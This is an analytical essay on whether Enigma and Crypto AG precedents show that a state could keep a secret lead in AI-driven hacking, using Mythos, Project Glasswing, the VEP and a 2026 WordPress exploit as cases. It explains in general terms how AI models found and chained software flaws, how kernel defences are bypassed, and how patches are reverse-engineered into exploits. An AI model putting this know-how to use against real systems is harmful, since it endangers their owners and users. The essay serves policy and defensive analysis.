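# Where codebreaking precedents fail as analogies for hidden AI cyber leads

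## Codebreaking precedents and what they are used to argue

Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, means reading encrypted messages without having the key. In a few cases, a state has kept a codebreaking success secret for a very long time. The two best known are Britain's reading of German Enigma messages in the Second World War, and the secret ownership of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Now that AI systems have become very good at finding security weaknesses in software, people cite these cases as analogies to suggest that the state or company with the best AI could have a hidden lead, meaning a secret advantage in finding or exploiting such weaknesses, and could keep it for years.

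### Enigma and Ultra

Enigma was a portable cipher machine that the German armed forces used to protect radio messages. Anyone with a receiver who knew Morse code could write down the letters of a transmission, so security depended on the machine. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through a set of rotating wheels. It then returned through the wheels and plugboard and lit a lamp under the enciphered letter. At least one wheel moved with every keystroke, so the same letter typed twice usually came out differently.

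The sender and receiver of an Enigma message had identical machines and needed identical settings. Codebooks gave each day's key, which specified the wheels and their order, the ring setting for each wheel, and the pairs of letters to connect on the plugboard. *MVUEH*, a website about one recovered message, describes the army procedure of 1941. The sender chose a three-letter starting position for each message, enciphered it, and put the result in the header. A receiver with the same daily key reversed the steps. An army Enigma used three wheels from a set of five, which allowed 60 wheel orders and 17,576 starting positions. Its ten plugboard cables could pair the letters in about 150 million million ways. The total was about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try one by one.

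The codebreakers got round that number by guessing parts of messages. Military messages were repetitive, so a codebreaker could guess that one contained a certain place name or stock phrase and line up the guess, called a crib, with the intercepted letters. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so the codebreaker could rule out any position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the intercept. For a remaining position, an electromechanical device called the bombe ran through the wheel settings and stopped at those consistent with the guess. A stop that led to readable German revealed the day's key, and because a whole network shared that key, the codebreakers could then read much of the day's traffic. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* describes how the early Polish codebreakers, then the British and the Americans, all concluded that only special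 machinery could break the ciphers fast enough to matter in war.

A recent case followed the same steps on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Carter Leffer asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to try the unsolved Enigma messages on a website about historical ciphers. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) recounts that the model picked an 82-letter army message of 10 July 1941 that every attempt since 2005 had failed to break. It guessed that the text contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, wrote its own simulated bombe, and recovered the key.

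Ultra was the British name for intelligence from breaking Enigma and other high-grade enemy ciphers. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940 and continued until Germany surrendered in May 1945. The public learned of Ultra only in the 1970s, almost thirty years after the war. Only the little over five years of wartime secrecy is evidence of how long a lead can survive in use, because the enemy could still react then.

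### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that did not build their own. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a classified CIA history and a parallel BND account to describe how the two agencies took over the firm and ran its hiring, product design and sales. They paid $5.75 million, according to the National Security Archive. According to Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists on technical matters, the CIA and the BND each held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA held all of them from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. The ownership stayed secret until February 2020, almost half a century after the agencies acquired the firm.

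Bletchley Park had to discover weaknesses in a machine that its German users believed was secure, whereas the owners of Crypto AG built weaknesses into their machines before selling them. They sabotaged the algorithm, the rule by which a machine scrambles a message, so that American and German codebreakers could easily unscramble it. A customer could change keys on schedule and follow every instruction in the manual, and the owners could still read its messages. The same owners designed the replacements when the market moved from mechanical gears to electronic circuits and then to software.

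More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. Miller reports that at times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages American codebreakers decoded came from these machines. The agencies tracked Egypt's negotiating strategy during the 1978 Camp David talks and read more than 19,000 messages during the Iran–Iraq War.

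The operation came under suspicion several times. Documents released in the 1970s contained incriminating letters between the company's founder and a pioneer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. Careless remarks by public officials, including President Reagan, tipped off foreign targets. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that the equipment was rigged, and the CIA's own history called the publicity devastating. The BND decided that the risk of exposure was too great and left the operation. The CIA bought its share and continued for another quarter of a century.

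The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its ties to the West. The Crypto AG operation was the longest-lived secret in this history and worked against governments that trusted a supplier, but it gave the CIA no direct access to the communications of its two main rivals.

### Flaws, zero-days, exploits and patches

Most AI-driven hacking concerns mistakes in software. Suppose the software in a hotel's card locks checks the room number on a card but mistakenly ignores the checkout date. This mistake is a flaw, or vulnerability, because it lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow, in this case opening the door for last week's guest. As long as the lock's maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. An exploit is the working procedure or code that uses the flaw to get in. Here it means using an old card after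 checkout, but for most software it is a program. A patch is the update in which the maker adds the missing date check. It protects a door only after the hotel installs it.

Intelligence agencies have collected zero-days for years. Buchanan (2017), in *Nobody But Us*, an essay on American signals intelligence, explains that when the government finds one, it can write an exploit and use it, or it can tell the software's maker, who will then patch the flaw. Buchanan wrote that comparatively few zero-days came to light each year at the time, and singled out Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, because it used at least five.

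AI has ended that scarcity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. It found flaws in code that every major operating system and browser runs, including a 27-year-old flaw in open-source software that experts considered secure. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, where tests with an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan, who has since served as a White House adviser on AI and now advises Anthropic, put Mythos close to the very best human experts and mentioned a simulated network break-in that would have taken a person ten hours. Other developers are not far behind. RUSI, a British defence think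 tank, points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and to a system from China's 360 Digital Security Group. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have such models already or to develop them in slightly less than a year. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that by December 2026 unreleased models at the two companies had also found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the companies and the American government had kept this to themselves for months.

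### The argument from precedent

In a July essay for PentesterLab (2026), Louis Nyffenegger, who founded the security-training company, compared maintainers of open-source software to the Allied commanders who relied on Bletchley Park. The commanders could not steer every convoy clear of every submarine without revealing to Germany that they were reading its messages. Maintainers release patches that anyone can read, and AI makes it easy to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it removes, so attackers can strike users who have not yet updated. Nyffenegger also wrote that today's exploits "do not survive a teaser tweet", whereas Bletchley Park kept its secret for decades, which suggests that a lead built on such exploits would not be durable.

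People who expect AI to give the first mover a large advantage have mostly used comparisons other than codebreaking. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that very advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as extreme skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk discussion of Mythos, brought up America's four-year atomic monopoly and the "happy times" that German U-boats enjoyed in 1942. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, described the first mover's advantage in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* as "significant but perishable". The full argument from codebreaking therefore combines the longevity of Ultra and Crypto AG with the size of the advantage these people expect from AI.

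The strongest form of the argument is that a state could preserve an AI cyber lead by hiding it, because people seldom repair a weakness they do not know they have. Wartime Germany was technically capable and had every reason to check its ciphers, yet it never established that Britain was reading them. Many of Crypto AG's customers went on buying despite public grounds for suspicion. Software offers many weaknesses that could be kept secret in this way, since some of the flaws that Mythos found had gone unnoticed for decades. A state with such a model would also have good reason to be discreet. Buchanan expects it to use the model for espionage and for quietly placing access in advance, and to want the capability "kept quiet so that people don't go looking for it".

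If Germany had replaced Enigma with a different machine, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park would have had to redo much of their work. An AI leader whose model finds flaws by the hundred could replace the ones it loses. This is the most serious part of the argument, because it does not require any single flaw to last.

### Four conditions

Ultra and Crypto AG show that a secret advantage can last for years. An AI lead can last in the same way only if four conditions hold.

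The advantage lasts only while the target leaves the weakness in place. The target can remove a weakness without learning that someone was using it, as the German navy did in 1942 when it added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' Enigma and shut the British out for most of the year. Crypto AG's owners were unusually protected from this because they designed whatever their customers bought next. Someone who secretly knows of a software flaw normally has no such control. The software's maker issues patches on its own schedule and may be searching the code with the same kind of model. Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Mythos for that purpose, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

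A hidden lead depends on rivals not finding the same weakness. In the 1940s the United States could attack Enigma and protect its own cipher machine, SIGABA, without conflict. Buchanan contrasts that with the present, when governments everywhere use the same operating systems and phones, so a flaw kept for use against a rival also leaves one's own computers open to attack. American agencies tried to resolve this conflict by keeping secret only weaknesses that "nobody but us", or NOBUS, could find or use. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. It is much harder to classify a flaw as NOBUS if a rival's AI model could find it next year.

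The target must not be able to see the exploitation. Britain intercepted German radio messages and decrypted them at home, so German operators had nothing to notice, and German inquiries into Enigma's security had to rely on circumstantial evidence. The readers of Crypto AG traffic also needed only a copy of each transmission. By contrast, a hacker who uses a software flaw usually has to send something to the target's computer. Buchanan points out that even when the flaw is a zero-day, some security products look for signs of what the intruder does next.

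Finally, the side with the lead must act on its gains without exposing their source. The Allies sent out reconnaissance aircraft to give Germany another explanation for their attacks, and sometimes left intelligence unused. An AI leader that only collects information could show the same restraint. Such restraint would be much harder if the leader wanted to shut down a power grid, or to deter a rival by revealing what it could do.

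The failure of one condition can cause another to fail. A target that notices an intrusion may learn which program to repair, and a rival that finds the same flaw may use it carelessly and get it patched for everyone. If the rival stays silent instead, the first holder still has access but no longer has a lead. For any one flaw, all four conditions must hold for as long as the holder wants an exclusive way in. A leader with a steady supply of flaws can tolerate losing individual ones, provided that new ones arrive at least as fast as old ones disappear, rivals do not build an equal supply, and no loss leads the target to the model that found the flaws.

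## Establish what the secret consists of

Britain's wartime secret was that Bletchley Park could recover Enigma keys. A state that leads in AI-driven hacking has to hide both the software flaws its model has found and the model itself. A flaw gives much less access than a broken cipher, and its holder can usually tolerate losing it, but losing exclusive control of the model is far more serious.

### One cipher, all of its traffic

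The codebreakers' method worked against the Enigma machine, so it threatened every German network that used one, although they never recovered the keys of some networks. When they did recover a network's keys, they could read messages from careful and careless operators alike.

Modern encryption can fail in the same way. Buchanan gives the example of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper can hear everything they send. The exchange needs a large prime number of a particular form, and much of the world's software reused the same few primes. Someone with enough computing power could therefore crack one prime and break the encryption wherever it was used. Buchanan cites an estimate that a supercomputer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one prime a year. The first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private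 networks, the encrypted links that organisations use to connect their offices and staff. Another would open about a fifth of the encryption that commonly protects web traffic.

Outsiders do not know for certain whether the NSA did this. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, two of the researchers who studied the weakness, concluded that it fit the known details of the agency's large-scale decryption better than any other explanation.

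Even agencies that can break encryption often find it easier to bypass it. They get into the phone or computer at one end of the conversation, where the message is readable, often through a flaw in the device's software.

### One flaw, some of the machines

A software flaw helps an attacker only if the target runs an affected version of the program with the relevant feature switched on, and the attacker can reach the program. Even then, the flaw may not let the attacker do anything useful.

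*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the model, describes several flaws in enough detail to show how much they differ. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw, was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began. An impossible starting point could make the code delete the last gap on its list and then try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine.

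Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use this flaw to crash it repeatedly, but not to read its files or run their own programs on it. An attacker could have used it to disrupt a network, though it would have been nearly useless for spying. It did not affect other operating systems, and OpenBSD's developers have since patched it.

Mythos also found a much more powerful flaw, 17 years old, in FreeBSD, a related operating system. Anyone on the internet could use it to take complete control of a machine without a password. The code copied part of an incoming message into a space too small to hold it, and the excess overwrote memory that determined what the computer would do next. Two common defences normally make this hard to exploit. One places a marker value in memory so that the system can detect an overflow, and the other loads the core of the operating system at an unpredictable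 address. FreeBSD's version of the first did not cover this code, and it did not use the second at all. But the flaw affected only machines running NFS, a service for sharing files over a network.

Linux was harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that an attacker could trigger many of them remotely. After several thousand scans, it still had not turned any of these into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed at the more limited task of gaining full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

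A working exploit usually took more than one flaw. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker write to the kernel's memory. Linux loads the kernel at a random address, so the attacker doesn't know what the write will damage. A second flaw, which lets the attacker read some of that memory, can reveal the address. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos combined two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working exploit. In one case, it linked four flaws to break out of a web browser's protections.

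A chain of flaws is more fragile than any single flaw in it, because patching any one of them breaks the chain. If each of four flaws independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next year, the chain has about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴). The attacker can repair a broken chain if another flaw that does the same job is available.

Some of the flaws Mythos found look more like broken ciphers. They were in widely used cryptography libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use for encryption, and some would have let an attacker decrypt communications or forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. In each case, the programmers had implemented a sound method incorrectly. Libraries that implemented the same method correctly were unaffected, and the flaw could be repaired with a software update, which is easier than any fix Germany could have made to Enigma.

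### The stock of flaws and the model that finds them

A state with many software flaws in reserve does not depend on any one of them. Commercial spyware makers worked this way before AI could do much of the search for flaws. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and cycled through them as technology companies released patches. A customer of such a firm might not notice when a flaw was patched.

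Unlike a chain, which breaks when any link fails, a reserve of separate ways into a target fails only when all of them do. Suppose a state has ten, each with a 50% chance of lasting the year. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all ten within the year is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Bletchley Park had no such reserve against the U-boats in 1942, so adding one rotor to their Enigma machines was enough to shut it out.

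AI makes the reserve of flaws cheap to refill. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the search produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, although nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), a Schneier on Security essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier, raised the possibility that attackers would look for flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand. A state that could do this reliably would hardly need a reserve, and the secret it had to protect would be the model.

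Very little of the rest of Anthropic's system was worth hiding, and Anthropic published the procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check whether the reported flaws were real and important.

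The choice of model made a large difference. In one experiment, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, into working exploits, and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had already found these flaws itself, so its weakness was in exploiting them.

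Concentrating this ability in one model brings back the weakness that the reserve seemed to remove. A model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it can run the same searches as its owner. The thief would not need elite hackers. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit in the morning. The owner would lose its lead, even though it would still have the model and all the flaws it had found, and it might not know about the theft.

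A rival can also develop the same capability without stealing anything. Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to find or exploit flaws, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. Every major AI developer is pursuing those improvements because customers pay for them. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* (2026) put the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading systems.

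An AI leader is in a worse position than Britain was. Britain lost nothing unless Germany came to suspect Enigma or changed it for some other reason. An AI leader can lose its exclusive position to a competitor that suspects nothing and is only trying to sell a better programming assistant.

The calculation for the reserve also changes, because the ten ways in no longer fail independently. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the target's software suppliers obtain an equally good model during the year and use it to find and remove every flaw in the leader's reserve. The leader's chance of keeping at least one way in cannot exceed 70 percent, whether it has ten flaws or a thousand. An equally good model might not find all the same flaws, in which case the leader would keep some. But adding more flaws of the same kind gives little protection against an event that threatens all of them.

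*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if software makers use AI to search their own code continuously and repair what they find, governments will have fewer exploitable flaws left to discover. A leader therefore also risks finding fewer and fewer flaws with its model, even if it keeps the model perfectly secret.

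The best argument that the leader can keep its advantage is that it can keep improving. If its model is stolen, it may have a better one within months, and imitators who are a year behind may stay a year behind. But that advantage would come from continued research, whereas Ultra was protected by secrecy. Bletchley Park also had to keep improving its methods, but no one was selling the public codebreaking machines that were a year behind its own.

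### The same software on both sides

The Allies could keep Enigma's weaknesses secret without making SIGABA easier to break, even though both were electromechanical rotor machines. American forces could take SIGABA only to places where they could protect it, and they had orders to destroy it before an enemy could capture it.

Windows, Buchanan's modern example, offers no such separation, because much of the American government uses it and a rival's armed forces may too. The most useful flaws tend to leave one's own side most exposed, because a program that runs on many of the target's computers probably runs on many of one's own.

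A government can protect itself a little without giving up the secret, by changing the settings on its most important networks or watching them for signs of the attack. It cannot do the same for every bank and hospital without telling many people. A patch from the software's maker would protect them all, but it would also protect the rival.

NOBUS, the American answer to this conflict, depended on advantages that other countries lacked. Buchanan explains that some came from geography, since many of the world's cables pass through American territory, and some from American companies that hold foreigners' data and must obey American courts. Others came from the NSA's mathematicians and supercomputers, or from knowledge of a flaw that an adversary was unlikely to find.

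Hayden's criterion was whether anyone else could exploit a weakness even if they knew about it. If nobody else could, as in his supercomputer example, he thought the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to have it repaired and could try to use it. The Diffie-Hellman weakness fits this description well, because even if its discoverers published everything they knew, an ordinary criminal would still lack the several hundred million dollars needed to exploit it.

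Most software flaws fail Hayden's test. Finding one may take a frontier AI model and a lot of computing, but the resulting exploit can run on a laptop. The difficulty of finding a flaw protects the secret only until someone else learns it, as the NSA discovered when its Windows exploit ETERNALBLUE leaked and other governments' hackers used it in 2017. A flaw that only the best model can find is therefore NOBUS in a much weaker sense than Hayden's example, because it stays exclusive only until the exploit leaks or a rival has an equally good model.

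Well before Mythos, Buchanan saw how hard such judgements are. He asked how one could know that another country could not develop the same method, and noted that foreign intelligence agencies hide their supercomputing power. He also argued that NOBUS was already failing in 2017, partly because adversaries had become more sophisticated and technology companies had begun to encrypt data by default.

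In 2026 the NSA was in almost exactly the situation he had described. It had early access to Mythos and, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (2026), tried the model on Microsoft's software, which some of the agency's own systems almost certainly use. Semafor later reported that the NSA was apparently also using Mythos for offensive hacking.

Microsoft had Mythos too. ProPublica, which obtained internal documents, reported that the company had used the model to find hundreds of flaws it classed as critical or important, in products including Microsoft 365 and Teams. A Microsoft engineering manager told colleagues that the flaws were "not profound and exotic, but they're real". Since Microsoft was searching its own code with the same model, the NSA could hardly assume that nobody else would find a flaw there.

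### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to keep a zero-day secret or report it. "Equities" means the competing interests of different parts of the government. An agency that has found or bought a flaw submits it for review, and officials from several agencies weigh its value for spying, law enforcement or military operations against the damage others could do with it.

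In *After the Flood* (2026), written with Jason Healey, Daniel recalls that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them. Buchanan writes that the general rule under President Obama was to exploit flaws in software that America's targets used and try to report flaws in American software. That rule is clear for a program that only the Iranian military uses, but it helps very little with Windows, which is American software that targets also use.

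The government has released few figures on how the process works in practice. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions. The other ten had first come up for review in earlier years, so a decision to keep a flaw secret is not necessarily permanent. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of the disclosed flaws the makers later patched.

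These were the first such numbers the government had published, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. They don't include how many flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate whether it usually discloses what it finds. Zetter Zero Day expected the number kept secret to rise under President Trump, whose administration had promised more government hacking.

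Officials from several agencies could review flaws individually when there were dozens of them. In September 2026 Daniel and Healey argued that the VEP had to change to handle the many flaws AI would soon find. Project Glasswing had found more than 23,000 flaws in its first six weeks, according to *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026). Private researchers found those flaws, so they did not have to go through the VEP. But if an intelligence agency ran a search on that scale and only one flaw in a hundred deserved a review, it would send the officials about 230 cases in six weeks, nearly six times the number they disclosed in all of 2023.

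The White House has set up a separate channel for repairing software flaws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's account of the plan, explains that the clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws and confirm which are real. Its members include the heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the director of the NSA. The NSA director therefore helps oversee the repair of software flaws while running an agency that needs some of them to remain unrepaired.

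The VEP also reviews flaws one at a time, while much of an AI leader's advantage is in its model. Anthropic made a far larger disclosure decision than any in the published VEP figures when it gave Mythos to Microsoft and the other organisations in Project Glasswing. This let software makers find thousands of flaws themselves, including any that an intelligence agency was already keeping secret. A government that wanted to preserve a hidden lead would have to influence who gets access to such models, and the VEP gives it no way to do that.

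## Estimate how quickly repairs end the lead

A government that secretly knows of a software flaw usually loses the use of it in stages. Someone else finds the flaw and tells the software's maker, the maker releases a patch, and the government's targets install it at different speeds. Germany could shut Bletchley Park out of a network in a single day, but it first had to decide to make a change that was much harder to organise than a software patch.

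### Changing a cipher and patching a program

Germany rarely made big changes to Enigma because each one took so much work. Someone in authority first had to suspect that the machine was unsafe. Engineers then had to design a change and manufacture the parts, and the armed forces had to deliver them to every unit on a network with new instructions. The whole network had to switch together, because a receiver with the old machine could not read messages from a sender using the new one.

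German naval inquiries had concluded that Enigma was secure, but the navy gave the U-boats a fourth rotor (wheel) as a precaution. When the U-boats began using it in the Atlantic on 1 February 1942, the British suddenly lost the ability to read their messages. The extra rotor could sit in any of 26 positions, so Bletchley Park's bombes, which worked through the settings of three rotors, would have needed about 26 times as long. Apart from a few isolated days, the British could not read the messages again until 13 December 1942, more than ten months later.

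The blackout did not cover other networks, and Britain went on reading much of the German air force's traffic. The blackout ended partly because the navy had kept the new machine compatible with the old one. With the fourth rotor in one position, the machine worked like a three-rotor Enigma, and the U-boats used it that way for short weather reports. In October 1942 British sailors took the codebook for those reports from a sinking submarine, U-559. The codebreakers could then guess the text of a weather report, attack the encrypted report with their existing bombes, and try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor on the day's other messages.

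Software makers need no such suspicion, because a programmer may come across a flaw while working on something else, or an outside researcher may report it. Users don't have to coordinate either, since a computer with the patch can normally still exchange data with one that lacks it. (Replacing a weakened encryption method is closer to the German problem, because both ends have to change.)

The two kinds of repair can have the same average effect but differ in how suddenly the holder loses access. Suppose Germany had a 5 percent chance each month of changing its cipher, and software makers find and fix 5 percent of a state's secret flaws each month. After a year, the codebreakers would have a 54 percent chance of still reading everything, and otherwise would read nothing. A state that started with a hundred flaws would have about 54 left. It could see its stock shrinking and look for replacements,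 while the codebreakers would get no warning.

This gradual decline depends on makers finding flaws a few at a time. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos. A state stockpiling Firefox flaws could have lost much of its stockpile with that one release.

### Project Glasswing's results

Most software makers cannot work at Mozilla's speed. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced about 23,000 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that the model produces, before anyone checks them. Outside security firms try to reproduce a sample, giving priority to the candidates that look most serious. Anthropic and the firms report those that prove real to the projects' maintainers,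 many of them volunteers, who then have to write, test and release patches. Anthropic also sends unchecked candidates directly to maintainers who ask for them.

The table compares the dashboard Anthropic (2026) put online in May with the version it posted on 2 November. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
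| Candidates that security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates they confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports include the unchecked ones, which made up 3,225 of the 5,087 in November.

By November the firms had confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate can't safely be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because the firms had reviewed only about one in six and the sample was not random. Their confirmed total also includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

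Maintainers have fallen far behind. Between May and November they received about 3,500 more reports and patched about 530 more flaws, so the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. If no new reports arrived and patching continued at the same rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years. These figures are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals and can miss patches that maintainers don't announce. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. In August, according to TNW (2026), Anthropic put $35 million of credits into an open-source security fund, partly to pay for patching.

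An outside count by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, is lower still. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The ledger also showed a jump in duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own entries turn out to describe one flaw. VulnCheck wrongly took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. By either count, 217 or 629, maintainers have patched only a small minority of the reported flaws.

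Maintainers do seem to patch serious flaws sooner. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity, or 14 percent. Subtracting those from the totals for all severities leaves 22 patches for 1,066 less serious reports, or about 2 percent. Some of the gap may come from unchecked reports that did not describe real flaws. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average taken so early leaves out the flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

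Companies can move faster when they repair their own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a generally available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The flaws that intelligence agencies value most are often in phones and operating systems, whose makers employ large security teams, so the open-source backlog probably overstates how long such a flaw would survive once the maker knew about it.

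### From release to installation

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, which may be long before everyone installs it. Organisations often delay because an update can break other software they rely on, so they test it first and prepare a way to undo it. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an assessment by CERT-EU, the European Union institutions' cybersecurity service, put the typical patching cycle at 30 to 60 days, but gave no dataset for the estimate. Together with Anthropic's figure of two weeks for writing a patch, that would give an attacker roughly six to eleven weeks between the maintainers learning of a serious flaw and a typical organisation closing it.

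Some users install repairs much faster. When WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, patched a dangerous pair of flaws in July 2026, it forced automatic updates on the affected versions. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to deal with the more urgent flaw. Even so, Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher Adam Kues had discovered the flaws, reported that millions of sites remained vulnerable after the automatic updates went out. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) warned Texas institutions about university websites that students set up years ago before graduating, often on servers missing from any inventory.

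CERT-EU also cited an estimate from Google's *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch. The new figure confirms that attackers can use many flaws as zero-days, but it is a poor guide to how long a secret flaw lasts, because it only includes flaws that somebody caught attackers using. It excludes any flaw that a state exploits undetected for five years, and any that the maker patches before an attacker finds it.

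### How a patch reveals the flaw

A maker can hardly repair a flaw without giving other people a way to find it. Anyone who compares the hotel lock's software before and after its patch will notice the new date check and can infer that an unpatched lock accepts expired cards. With real programs, an attacker compares the two versions, works out which changes affect security, looks for an input that the old version handles wrongly, and then turns that input into a working exploit. This used to take skilled people hours or days, and a language model can now do much of it.

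The WordPress patch of 17 July gave attackers such an opportunity. WordPress lets a visitor bundle several requests into one. It checked permissions for the bundled requests in one pass and carried them out in another, and a malformed request could make it carry out one request under the permission check meant for another. This let an attacker use a second flaw to send commands to the site's database, create an administrator account and take control of the site. The attacker needed no password, and the site's owner didn't have to click on anything.

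According to UT Austin RSOC, attackers were using the flaws about 90 minutes after WordPress released the patch. Wordfence, which sells WordPress firewalls, reports in *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) that the first suspicious probing came at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to reach the database 13 minutes later. Tenable (2026) found that several people had published exploit code within hours, and linked this to AI tools that make it easier to compare versions. Kues did not publish the full technical explanation until 20 July.

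Attackers had more than the patch to work with. Searchlight Cyber published an advisory the same day, along with a tool for checking whether a site was vulnerable, so everyone knew the update contained something important. The earliest attacks Wordfence saw tried only parts of the method. Tenable quotes a researcher who saw the first signs of the complete exploit in use on 20 July, which was still only three days after the patch.

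If a state had been secretly using the WordPress flaws, it would have lost its advantage over other attackers that weekend. It could still have entered the millions of sites without the update, but so could criminals and rival governments, and the owners now had a reason to look for intruders. One researcher would have ended the state's lead without knowing about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the researcher, Kues, found the flaws with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

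It would still have kept access to any site it had already entered. A patch does not remove an administrator account that an intruder has created, so security firms told site owners to check for unfamiliar accounts even after updating. Codebreakers who only listen have no such access to fall back on. When the U-boats changed machines in 1942, Britain kept the messages it had already collected but could read almost none of the new ones.

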